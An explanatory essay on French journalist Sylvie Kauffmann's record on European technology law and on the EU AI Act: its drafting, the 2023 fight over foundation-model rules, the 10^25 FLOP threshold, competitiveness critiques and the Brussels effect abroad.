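# Sylvie Kauffmann on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

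## Sylvie Kauffmann's work and her published views on Europe and technology

Sylvie Kauffmann (born 1955) is a French journalist who writes on foreign affairs for the Paris daily Le Monde and contributes opinion columns to the Financial Times. She usually writes about Russia, the war in Ukraine, French and German policy, and Europe's dealings with the United States, which now include technology law. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act between 2022 and 2024. Commentators on European affairs now argue over whether such laws hold back European companies, whether other countries adopt similar ones, and what Europe should do when the US government presses it to weaken them.

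### Career

Kauffmann studied law and politics in Aix-en-Provence, trained as a journalist in Paris and joined the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). It sent her to London in 1980, then to Warsaw, Nouméa in New Caledonia and, in 1986, Moscow. In *Le débat d'idées est essentiel dans une démocratie*, an interview for the journal *Hermès* (Chapelain, 2021), she said she reached Moscow just after the Chernobyl disaster and once spent a whole day driving around the city's cemeteries, looking for the graves of firefighters killed by the disaster. She found twelve fresh graves that gave the men's names but not their occupation or how they died. She said those years taught her to doubt and to ask why someone is telling her something.

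She moved to Le Monde while still in Moscow, and from 1988 to 1993 she covered the end of communist rule in Central and Eastern Europe. She then spent eight years in the United States, three in Washington and five in New York, until August 2001. Washington was "a bit of a lesson in humility" because Le Monde's readers do not vote in American elections, so European correspondents had to band together to get an interview with a senator. After a posting in South-East Asia, she was editor-in-chief in 2010–11, the first woman in the job, according to *Sylvie Kauffmann*, a 2022 biography from the Robert Bosch Academy, the Berlin fellowship programme where she spent the second half of that year.

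Kauffmann's task as editor was partly technological. Le Monde's website staff worked on a separate floor behind a badge-controlled door and dreaded being absorbed into what she called the old machine of the newspaper. She spent a month working among them before the two newsrooms began to build common structures.

Kauffmann's Berlin fellowship led to *Les Aveuglés* (roughly "the blinded", 2023), a book about how Paris and Berlin left the way open for Vladimir Putin's Russia. It is her main book on European policy, and it concerns security.

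Her biographies differ on her current title. ICDS's *Sylvie Kauffmann*, which the Estonian defence think tank updated on 3 April 2025, describes her as Le Monde's editorial director and foreign affairs columnist. Institut Jacques Delors' *Sylvie Kauffman*, an undated page that mentions the 2023 book, describes her as "foreign affairs columnist and former editor-in-chief" and does not mention an editorial directorship. Both call her a foreign affairs columnist, so that is the safe description. The Delors page also lists her as a board member of the institute, a pro-European think tank in Paris, and of the European Council on Foreign Relations.

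### The three laws

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to the risk a system poses. Charistakis (2025) describes four levels of risk. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, regulates high-risk systems, requires transparency where risk is limited, and imposes few duties on the rest. High-risk systems are used in areas where errors can seriously harm people, such as hiring or credit. Most duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, such as chatbots. Barichella (2025) sees the Act's "technology-neutral" definition of AI, which is not tied to one technique, as a strength. He also warns that AI is hard to define, that lobbying continues, and that the industry changes faster than regulators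 can follow. According to Arnould's *Comprendre l'AI Act*, political agreement was reached on 9 December 2023 and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans, which cover practices such as social scoring, applied first, from February 2025.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content and the risks they create. For instance, a platform that removes a user's post must tell the user why. Europeans and the Trump administration disagree over whether the law amounts to censorship. Velliet (2026), writing for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, argues that it requires transparency, not censorship, and urges Europeans to explain this precisely.

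The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that sets rules in advance for the largest digital platforms. Ordinary antitrust law starts from a suspected abuse and works slowly. According to Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, the European Commission, the EU's executive, took seven years to rule in the Google Shopping case, which concerned how Google favoured its own price-comparison service in search results. The EU created the DMA partly to act faster. Meyers (2025) observed in *Can European tech regulation survive Trump 2.0?* that most of the EU's recent digital laws have weighed disproportionately on American technology giants. This makes the laws a natural subject for a columnist who writes about Europe and the United States.

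### Her record on technology

Kauffmann was involved in an earlier dispute over European digital law. In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to remove search results linking to personal information about an individual in Spain, and the press called the principle a "right to be forgotten". Google set up an advisory council to help it weigh privacy against the public's interest in information. CMSWire's *Google, EU on Collision Course Over So-Called Right to Forget* names Kauffmann as one of its eight members, alongside the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

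The council had to decide whether the right to be forgotten should apply outside Europe. Privacy regulators wanted Google to remove results worldwide because people in Europe could still find them by switching to another of Google's domains, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google panel* explained. In its report of February 2015, which was not legally binding, the council recommended removal within Europe only. It acknowledged that worldwide removal might protect people more completely but worried that repressive governments would cite the precedent, according to IAPP's *Google Advisors Recommend Limited RTBF Scope*. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister, dissented. None of this coverage gives Kauffmann's own reasons, and panel members can endorse a compromise for different reasons.

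Kauffmann spoke directly about a European technology law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, in her 2021 interview with Chapelain. She said Europe is very good at drawing up norms but "unfortunately" less good than the United States at technological innovation, which it should make one of its ambitions. She said many people in the American technology industry side with the Europeans on data protection, privately or publicly, but the claim that such rules kill innovation has stuck. She thought Europeans should have hit back at once, and said they want citizens to remain in control of the tools, not to kill technological power. In her view, such initiatives should be an example to the rest of the world, but Europe was bad at promoting them.

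Kauffmann clearly defends the GDPR in this passage, but the interview does not discuss AI, although the Commission had published its first draft of the AI Act a few months earlier, in April 2021. The GDPR protects personal data, while the AI Act regulates products according to their risk, so someone could easily favour the first and think the second clumsy or premature. The passage is good evidence that Kauffmann did not regard European rule-making as an embarrassment in 2021, but it does not establish what she thinks of duties for AI developers.

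In the same interview she talked at greater length about social networks, which worried her for political reasons. She thought the internet had at first done journalists some good, because well-informed readers could now challenge them and knock them off their pedestal. But with social networks, she said, "there are no more rules". She recalled watching Fox News before bed in Washington, waking up to CNN, and finding that their versions of the same events had nothing in common. She feared France was heading the same way, although French broadcasting law gave it some protection in theory. Her concerns were close to those behind the DSA, which was then a draft, but she did not say what the law should require of platforms.

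For the years since 2023, the accessible record contains no signed column, interview or panel remark by Kauffmann about the AI Act, the DSA, the DMA or the companies they regulate. That record is narrow. It does not take in her weekly column in Le Monde, the likeliest place for her to have discussed them, and for the Financial Times it consists of headlines. QOSHE's *Sylvie Kauffmann*, a page on a website that aggregates newspaper columns, has twelve from August 2024 to November 2025:

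| Date | Headline in the Financial Times | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2024 | Macron's temporising keeps a divided France on edge | French party deadlock |
| 14 October 2024 | Europe urgently needs a dose of Franco-German couples therapy | Paris and Berlin |
| 28 November 2024 | Merkel's memoir reveals her blind spots on Russia | German policy on Russia |
| 8 December 2024 | France's political institutions are creaking | The French constitution |
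| 11 February 2025 | Trump is forcing Europe to a reckoning on Ukraine | Fear of a Trump–Putin deal |
| 18 March 2025 | Europe's moment is more than reheated Gaullism | Strategic autonomy |
| 29 April 2025 | Europe can find strength in its solitude | Europe without its ally |
| 4 June 2025 | Europe, the US and the question of values | Transatlantic differences |
| 11 July 2025 | Russia is digging in for the long haul in Ukraine | Putin's war |
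| 29 August 2025 | Trump is oblivious to Europe's history | Trump, Russia and Ukraine |
| 11 October 2025 | How domestic deadlock brought Jupiterian Macron back to earth | Macron's weakness at home |
| 27 November 2025 | France isn't ready to send its children into battle | Conscription |

None of the twelve headlines mentions AI or digital regulation. Even her column of 11 February 2025, the closing day of the international AI summit that France hosted in Paris, was about Ukraine. But the list comes from an aggregator, may have gaps and stops before 2026, and a column with a general headline can still discuss a particular law for several paragraphs. The June column on values is the most likely to do so, because by then the two sides were quarrelling over free speech online, among other things.

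### Europe and the United States

Her general outlook is much better documented. In a June 2021 Le Monde column, she discussed lectures by the historian Luuk van Middelaar and argued that Europe urgently needed a story to tell about itself. She later told Chapelain that the old story, Franco-German reconciliation, was an extraordinary achievement but belonged to the last century for younger people. She wanted a positive new story built on Europe's diversity and social solidarity, including the welfare state. She also wanted Europeans to explain why they believe in their model, without trying to export it.

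She knows from experience how awkward that diversity is. In 2012 she helped to launch Europa, a joint supplement of six large newspapers from six countries. The editors met in English and got on well, and the Polish and German colleagues brought angles the French had not thought of. But the articles arrived in five foreign languages and needed translating. The papers had also hoped for six times as many advertisers and discovered, in her words, that there is no European advertising market. She sees the same trouble in diplomacy. At a dinner in Minsk with about a dozen ambassadors, most of them from EU countries, she was struck by how much more the Europeans saw together than the American envoy could alone. But she also noticed that the American did not need fifty states to agree unanimously before acting.

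In 2021 Kauffmann said that Europeans and Americans share the same democratic values and differ over the welfare state. The headlines and summary lines on her 2025 columns are harsher about the United States. In March the Financial Times presented President Macron's campaign for strategic autonomy, the idea that Europe should be able to act without depending on Washington, as apparently vindicated. In April it described Europe as "alone and betrayed by its most important ally". The June summary line was about principles that differ on either side of the Atlantic and referred to what the Trump administration calls "western civilisation", which leaves open whether Kauffmann had changed her mind about America or was objecting to one government. Newspaper editors commonly write such lines themselves, so they are only a rough guide to a column's argument and often miss its nuances.

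Kauffmann's published views on strategic autonomy do not show whether she prefers strict or light AI rules. Many Europeans who support strategic autonomy also support technological sovereignty, Europe's ability to run and govern its digital systems without depending on foreign firms or governments. But strategic autonomy has its roots in defence policy, and a supporter of it could want strict AI rules as an expression of independence or lighter ones so that European companies can grow.

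### Signed columns and unsigned editorials

Le Monde itself has taken positions on technology companies. It published *The EU Must Stand up to Musk and Zuckerberg* (2025) on 10 January, just before Donald Trump returned to office, and *Responding to the US Tech Offensive* (2025) later that month. The translation site Watching America, which posted the second piece on 27 January 2025, dates the original to 24 January 2024, almost certainly a slip for 2025. Both pieces carry the byline "by Le Monde" without a writer's name.

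Kauffmann could have written either editorial. According to her Robert Bosch Academy biography, she writes editorials as well as a weekly column, and Europe's response to Trump falls within her subject area. But unlike a signed column, an unsigned editorial represents the newspaper's view rather than its writer's. Several people may contribute to it, and whoever drafts it may be arguing a position that colleagues chose. Without a byline or a statement from Kauffmann that she wrote a particular editorial, neither piece is evidence of what she thinks about Musk, Zuckerberg or the EU's digital laws.

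Kauffmann sits on the board of the Jacques Delors Institute, which published Barichella's largely favourable study of the AI Act's approach in April 2025. Her board seat is likewise no reason to attribute the study's views to her.

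## Whether regulation holds back European AI

In 2021 Kauffmann regretted that Europeans had not answered the claim that their rules kill innovation, but she had a privacy law in mind. Two years later President Macron and the French AI start-up Mistral made a similar claim about the AI Act. They objected to its rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission had not proposed in 2021.

### How the law came to cover chatbots

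The Commission's April 2021 proposal tied a system's risk level to its use. That works poorly for a model that can draft a contract, write code and tutor a child, because its developer cannot know which of these a customer will want.

The Council, where the member governments negotiate, added general-purpose systems to its version of the Act in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) describe these steps in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, an article in Le Monde that eleven other AI specialists also signed.

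Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025 that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a highly critical blog post. Elon Musk and others signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that AI might extinguish humanity. The terms of both the Commission and the Parliament ended in spring 2024, so everyone wanted a law quickly. European Review of Books' *The EU’s artificial intelligence act, reviewed* also explains the law as a response to widespread fear.

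The dates support only part of this story. According to Silicon Continent, the Council was a week from finishing its draft when ChatGPT appeared, and that draft already covered general-purpose systems. So ChatGPT probably doesn't explain why the law covers them. It better explains why the Parliament wanted so much more six months later, and why nobody stopped to rework the risk categories.

### November 2023

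Piquard (2023) reported in *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l’IA* that by October 2023 negotiators were discussing a compromise that would put duties only on the most important models. These might be identified by the computing power used to train them, or by their number of users or business customers in the EU. Numeum, a lobby group for French digital companies, warned of a "dangerous straitjacket for innovation", and Macron and Mistral shared this view. By contrast, Adrienne Williams of DAIR, an AI ethics research organisation, complained that negotiators had diluted the Parliament's text, which put stricter rules on models of every size.

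Then France, Germany and Italy resisted any binding rules for these models. According to Bengio and his co-signatories, the talks were moving towards a voluntary code of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company to consider. France's Mistral had raised $113 million in June 2023 and Germany's Aleph Alpha about $500 million in early November, according to press reports cited in La Grande Conversation's *Gardien de l’innovation numérique* (2024). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had joined Mistral, pushed to loosen the rules.

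Charistakis quotes Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch as saying the Act would "cause a catastrophe" for European AI. The case for not regulating the models themselves is stronger than that remark suggests. The Commission had designed the Act to regulate finished products in the settings where they are used. A bank that uses a language model to decide on loans knows who the applicants are and how a mistake would affect them, while the model's developer knows neither. Documentation and testing also cost a small company proportionally more than they cost Google. And strict duties on models might discourage developers from releasing them for anyone to download, as Mistral did with some of its own. Yann LeCun, then Meta's research director, told Piquard that a debate centred on the dangers of future superintelligence would threaten that kind of openness.

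The fourteen specialists replied in Le Monde on 27 November, also arguing from the interests of European industry. They explained that generative AI is developed in two phases. A developer first trains a foundation model on enormous quantities of data, and then a company builds it into either a general system such as ChatGPT or one for a particular industry. They wrote that foundation models are "notoriously" unreliable and that even their designers do not know precisely how they work. If the law put nearly all the duties on companies in the second phase, those companies would be responsible for defects that came from their suppliers. Europe's industrial successes in aircraft, cars, health and energy rest on the safety of critical functions, so its manufacturers had a lot to lose.

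They therefore defended the Parliament's version, which required developers to manage risks, give companies further down the chain full and intelligible documentation, and submit their models to independent experts before release and regularly afterwards. A voluntary code would leave all this uncertain. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament steering the Act, had similarly told Piquard a month earlier that experience with social networks had already shown voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

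The specialists had the better argument on responsibility. A hospital supplier cannot examine the training data of a model it rents, so if it had to guarantee the model's reliability, it would have to guess or avoid using the model. The bank example does not answer this, because knowing the loan applicants does not help the bank find a fault inside the model. The specialists were less convincing when they said that compliance would serve as a label of trust and give European developers a competitive advantage. They offered no evidence that customers would pay for such a label, and Mistral, one of the developers that was supposed to benefit, evidently did not believe them. The dispute was partly about whether the many European companies that use models matter more than the few that train them.

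### The compromise and the 10^25 line

The deal of 9 December 2023 kept binding rules but split them into two levels. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

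The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from), and then by six. Here are two invented models of the same size:

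| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Model B | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

Model A's provider has only the basic duties. Model B's provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the testing and incident reporting, although the two models might behave almost identically. The threshold uses training computation as a stand-in for capability because computation is easier to measure. Because it is a crude measure, the Act allows exceptions both ways. B's provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can place A in the higher group on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

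The final Act included something from both camps of November 2023. Bengio's side got legal duties for developers, but no general requirement that independent experts do the testing. The three governments got their code of conduct in a lesser role, as a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the law. According to Arnould's chronology, the Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council adopted it on 21 May.

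### What the critics say it costs

Model developers carry only part of the burden. Ho-Dac (2024) points out in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* that the Act phases in duties for public and private organisations all along the chain. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These costs, between 5% and 9% of the system's value, seem bearable, but the Commission was forecasting the costs of a law it wanted, and the text grew afterwards.

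Critics worry more about products that never reach Europe. Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur who is building a tutor that adjusts each lesson to what a child has not yet understood. He said he would stay out of the European market because his product would soon be illegal there. The Act treats such a tutor as high-risk because it assesses pupils and steers their learning, so he would need risk management, data controls, logging, human oversight and a formal conformity assessment. The GDPR adds limits on collecting data about pupils and on fully automated decisions. But the Act bans only one feature, inferring pupils' emotions to respond to their frustration, and allows the rest under conditions, so "illegal" is too strong. The entrepreneur may still have made a sensible business decision, since a small company can find a market not worth the trouble even when the law allows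 its product. But this is one case, and nobody knows how many others have decided the same.

Legal uncertainty adds to the expense. Silicon Continent counts an AI Office, a board of national representatives, a scientific panel and an advisory forum at European level, plus at least one market surveillance authority in each of the 27 member states. Every authority's staff must have an "in-depth understanding" of subjects from data and computing to fundamental rights, and EU officials already report trouble filling such posts. Companies might therefore get different answers in different countries, or wait a long time for an answer. Hundreds of pages of guidelines, codes and templates also cover general-purpose models.

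Mazzini's change of mind is awkward for the Act's supporters because few people know the text as well as he does. He told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that the EU should "stop it and undo what already applies", or else change it substantially, and that closing specific legal gaps would have been better than one big law. But his complaint about the rush of 2023 applies mainly to the chapter on general-purpose models. He has also changed his mind about the high-risk categories that the critics most want to suspend, but these were already in his own draft of 2021, which he wrote before ChatGPT and without that pressure.

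The most influential critic is Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy. Von der Leyen asked him for a report on European competitiveness, which he delivered on 9 September 2024. The Assemblée nationale's *Résumé du rapport de M. Mario Draghi* (2024) counts 170 proposals in it. In a passage Collison quotes in *Draghi on Europe*, Draghi argued that limits on storing and processing data raise costs and keep companies from assembling large data sets for training AI. He said that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that young ones may choose not to operate in Europe at all. In September 2025 he went further and called for suspending the high-risk phase, then due in August 2026, until Europe better understood its drawbacks. He wanted regulators to judge models afterwards, by their actual capabilities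 and demonstrated risks. Companies would then need to take far fewer precautions, but regulators would often act only after someone had been harmed.

Social Europe's *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* reverses Draghi's point about large companies, arguing that simplifying digital law, including the GDPR, would help entrenched technology giants more than start-ups. Each side can be right about different rules. Requiring the same paperwork from companies of every size favours Google over a company of thirty people. Rules that apply only above a high threshold, such as the DMA or the AI Act's requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, fall on the giants, which would gain most if those rules were repealed.

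### Capital, markets and energy

Defenders of the Act mostly accept that Europe has fallen behind, but they dispute the cause. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names persistent underfunding, separate national markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure as the real obstacles, and warns that deregulation could sacrifice democratic safeguards without removing any of these obstacles. ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) goes further and argues that the real problem is a lack of common rules.

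Much of the best evidence for this view comes from Draghi himself. He reports that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European, a figure geekway repeats in *European Competitiveness, and How Not to Fix It*. Lundvall and Mazzucato, economists who otherwise find his report uninspired and want governments to shape markets more actively, cite its finding that European companies spent €270 billion less on research and development than American ones in 2021. According to Fondation Robert Schuman, Draghi estimates that the remedy would take another €800 billion of investment a year, which would raise investment from 22% to 27% of GDP. Lower compliance costs alone would not produce that much investment.

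Energy matters too, because training and running large models takes a lot of electricity. Fortune (2026) reports that electricity can cost two to three times as much in Europe as in the United States, and fragmented networks make renewable power hard to distribute. According to the same article, many European business leaders agree with Draghi about regulation, including Erik Ekudden, chief technology officer of the telecoms company Ericsson.

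Kauffmann (2025) called President Biden's Inflation Reduction Act "a gigantic protectionist plan" that ended up drawing European industry to the United States. She listed the act among the affronts Europe had put up with from a friendly president in *Faut-il traiter les Etats-Unis non plus comme un concurrent*, a signed column of 5 February. The column was about Europe's alliance with the United States, not AI.

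Money still dominated the French discussion in 2026. In June the government announced €655 million of investment in AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory beside the hundreds of billions going into AI in the United States. The comparison is a little unfair, since the American total is largely private spending, but even a tenfold increase in the French programme would leave an enormous gap. On 3 December Macron called for more public and private investment, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). The older worry that Europe will miss the AI revolution also remains. Marcel Salathé, of the Swiss technical university EPFL, argued in November that this is the real danger of AI, in Atlantico's *L’IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l’Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026).

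### Can the figures separate the causes?

Silicon Continent counts the large foundation models that companies produced in 2024: 40 in the United States, 15 in China and three in the EU. The AI Act entered into force only in August of that year, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Fear of the coming rules may have put off some investors, but it can hardly account for a gap of that size. The gap is not new either. La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) notes that each major wave of digital technology, from web browsers and search engines to social networks and cloud computing, began in the United States. Several of those waves came long before the GDPR or the AI Act.

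The GDPR is a better place to look for an effect, because companies have had to comply with it since 2018. Draghi said that it had raised the cost of data for European businesses by about 20% relative to American ones, and Silicon Continent also cites research that found harm to start-up funding. Economists can study such a law by comparing how European and American companies changed after it took effect. This method accounts for lasting differences between the two continents, such as the size of their capital markets, and for shocks that hit both equally, but not for other changes that affected only Europe in the same years. A 20% rise in the cost of data is serious for a company that trains models, but it does not show how many more models Europe would have built otherwise, and it comes from a privacy law whose duties differ from those of the AI Act.

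The investment figures have a different weakness. They show that European companies spend less, but not why. Investors who expect heavy compliance costs will put in less money, so regulation could be part of the reason capital is scarce. The cause could equally be small national markets in which start-ups cannot grow. Draghi blamed both, and Europe has hardly begun to address either. A year after his report, the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, found that work had started on 43 of the 383 recommendations it counted, or about 11%, according to *Rapport Draghi*. Another group put the share at 14%.

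Researchers cannot properly test the effect of the high-risk duties, the part of the Act that Draghi and Mazzini most want to stop, until companies have been subject to them for some time. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay these duties. Once they have applied for long enough, researchers could compare European makers of hiring software with makers of similar office software that the Act does not regulate, before and after the duties began. The study would still leave out developers who never came to Europe, such as the American with the tutoring program.

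## Whether the AI Act sets rules for the rest of the world

Kauffmann had persuasion in mind when she said in 2021 that Europe's privacy law should be an example to the rest of the world. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University in New York, argues that EU rules spread because foreign companies want to sell to Europeans, which doesn't require persuading anyone. She named this the Brussels effect. The Japan Times' *Europe sets global tech standards* (2022) pointed out that none of the companies usually called "Big Tech" is European. Europe's influence over them therefore has to come from its customers.

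### Bradford's theory

The effect can be de facto, when a company applies EU rules to its customers in other countries although no law there requires it, or de jure, when another government writes similar rules into its own law. The de facto form can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows the EU standard everywhere loses little if its own government adopts it, and may even lobby for it so that local competitors bear the same cost.

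Bradford sets five conditions:

- The market must be big enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
- The regulator must have the capacity to enforce its rules, which takes expert staff and penalties that hurt.
- The standards must be strict. If another country's are stricter, companies will build to those instead.
- The target must be "inelastic", meaning that companies can't escape by moving. An investment fund can leave Paris for Singapore, but a company with French customers has to follow the rules that protect them wherever it has its headquarters.
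- The product must be hard to divide. One version that satisfies the strictest rules must be cheaper than separate versions for separate regions.

The GDPR is the model for how EU rules spread abroad. Apple and Microsoft now broadly use it as their global privacy standard, partly because different policies in each market would be costly and cumbersome, Bradford wrote in *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*, an August 2025 opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune. Data about people in many countries also passes through the same systems, which makes it awkward to separate by country. But many technology firms apply only parts of the GDPR worldwide, according to the Centre for European Reform's *Ignore the nay-sayers* (2023). Governments had their own reason to follow the GDPR, which was to keep data flowing to and from the EU. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum,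 2025) cites California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's 2020 data protection law as inspired by the GDPR.

Some products are easy to divide by region. Under the "right to be forgotten", on which Kauffmann helped to advise Google, the company could remove a link from its European sites and leave it on the others.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, assessed the conditions for AI while the Act was still a proposal. They thought the EU did well on the first three because its market for AI products was large and multinational companies already served much of it, its rules were likely to be the strictest, and it had experience writing workable regulation. They also expected demand for some AI products to be fairly inelastic, meaning that customers would keep buying if compliance made a product slightly more expensive or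 less capable.

Divisibility was the difficult condition because it varies from product to product. Some rules force "early forking", in which a company changes something basic at the start of development and then has to maintain two sets of technology in parallel. Others require only a notice on a screen. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected a de facto effect for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal software and some biometric systems. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. The high-risk category would cover only an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They added that developers of foundation models might build in some EU requirements so that products based on their models would comply by default.

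They also expected other governments to borrow from the Act, especially the EU's close trading partners, and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States. They doubted that much of the DMA or DSA would have a strong de facto effect.

### A developer's choice

A hypothetical American company sells software that sorts job applications, a use the Act treats as high-risk. Before compliance costs, it earns €30 million a year in the EU and €70 million elsewhere. Meeting the Act's requirements costs €6 million a year. If the company sells the compliant version everywhere, it loses another €2 million because the added human review drives away some customers outside Europe. If it keeps a looser version for those customers, it must maintain and test two products, which costs €5 million.

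The first row below gives its yearly profit under each choice, in millions of euros. The other rows change one number each.

| | One compliant version everywhere | Separate EU version | No EU sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 30 + 70 − 6 − 2 = **92** | 30 + 70 − 6 − 5 = 89 | 70 |
| Splitting costs only €1 million | 92 | 30 + 70 − 6 − 1 = **93** | 70 |
| EU earnings are only €5 million | 5 + 70 − 6 − 2 = 67 | 5 + 70 − 6 − 5 = 64 | **70** |

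The €6 million compliance bill appears in both of the first two columns, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It affects only whether the company sells in Europe at all. The company adopts EU rules worldwide when a second version would cost more than the business it would lose by applying those rules elsewhere. Higher compliance costs therefore push small sellers out of the EU without giving large ones any more reason to apply its rules in other markets. The American entrepreneur with the tutoring program is in the bottom row.

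### What companies have done

The largest developers have not left the EU. Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted that the company might not offer its products there because of regulation, then withdrew the threat within days.

Delay is more common. By January 2025 technology firms were increasingly withholding new services from Europeans and blaming EU laws, according to the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025). In June 2026 Atlantico's *Siri / UE* (2026) warned that major AI features might arrive late in the EU or not at all. But companies often blame laws other than the AI Act. Apple, for example, blamed the DMA when it held back its first set of AI features in 2024. Such cases are consistent with Siegmann and Anderljung's doubts about the DMA. They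 are poor evidence about the AI Act, but they show that companies can treat Europe separately when they want to.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is closer to a direct test of the Act's influence outside Europe. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft chose to sign it, according to Bradford, who thought they hoped to build trust with users, pre-empt other regulation and streamline their policies around the world. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

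Signing the code commits a company to a way of complying only in Europe, but some of the code's measures are hard to confine to one continent. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, or protects it better against theft, everyone who uses that model benefits. Summaries of training data and incident reports to the Commission are mostly paperwork for Europe. A de facto global effect is therefore most plausible for testing and security, but it is hard to measure because OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed. The EU may have made permanent what these companies were already doing, which would be useful, though less significant than changing their behaviour.

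*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. The analysis found that nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and more of these are based in the United States than in any other country. The article attributes this to the Act's reach, which extends to foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output, and to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

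These figures show that companies abroad are paying attention to the Act, but not that they apply it outside the EU, since an American firm with European customers has good reason to mention a law under which it could be fined. The article itself warns that "influence is not the same as impact". The "nearly half" is also a share of the companies that cite the Act, so if most of the 3,000 are outside the EU, foreign companies could be much less likely than European ones to mention it.

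Nobody can yet check the most specific part of the 2022 forecast, which covers products such as medical devices and software for managing workers, because the high-risk duties have been delayed.

### Copies and resemblances

Legislators in South Korea and California have read much the same news about chatbots as those in the EU, and would probably have written some similar rules without the AI Act. An unusual feature shared with the AI Act, or a statement by the drafters that they worked from the European text, would be better evidence of copying than similar rules alone.

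South Korea is the best candidate for a country that has followed the EU's example. Bradford says that it "passed a version of the A.I. Act", and its law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk one. But the Korean law leaves out the parts of the EU act that companies fear most. It has no list of banned uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000.

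The evidence that the AI Act influenced California is weaker. A commentator in Modern Diplomacy's *Beyond NVIDIA's Hype* (2025) says that the state's new AI bill was modelled on the Act, but offers no evidence. California's September 2025 law on the most powerful models requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, much like the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. But it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the 10^26 figure before the EU had agreed on its own, so California is at least as likely to have drawn on an American source.

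Bradford also lists Australia, Brazil, Canada and India as countries working on AI laws, and argues that Trump's deregulation looks increasingly like the exception among large democracies. Unfinished laws are weak evidence, though. Canada's main AI bill had already died in January 2025, when parliament was suspended. China has binding rules on AI, but some of them serve its censorship. Siegmann and Anderljung had also noted in 2022 that China had less to copy because it started early.

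Crum points out that the statement adopted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 also echoes many of the AI Act's concerns, without naming the Act as a source. China and all the EU's members supported the statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

### Would a copy protect anyone?

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the Act to spread and worry about it. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and they have not given it a general power to protect fundamental rights. The drafters therefore used the EU's power over the single market to write a product-safety law, under which providers usually check their own systems against technical requirements.

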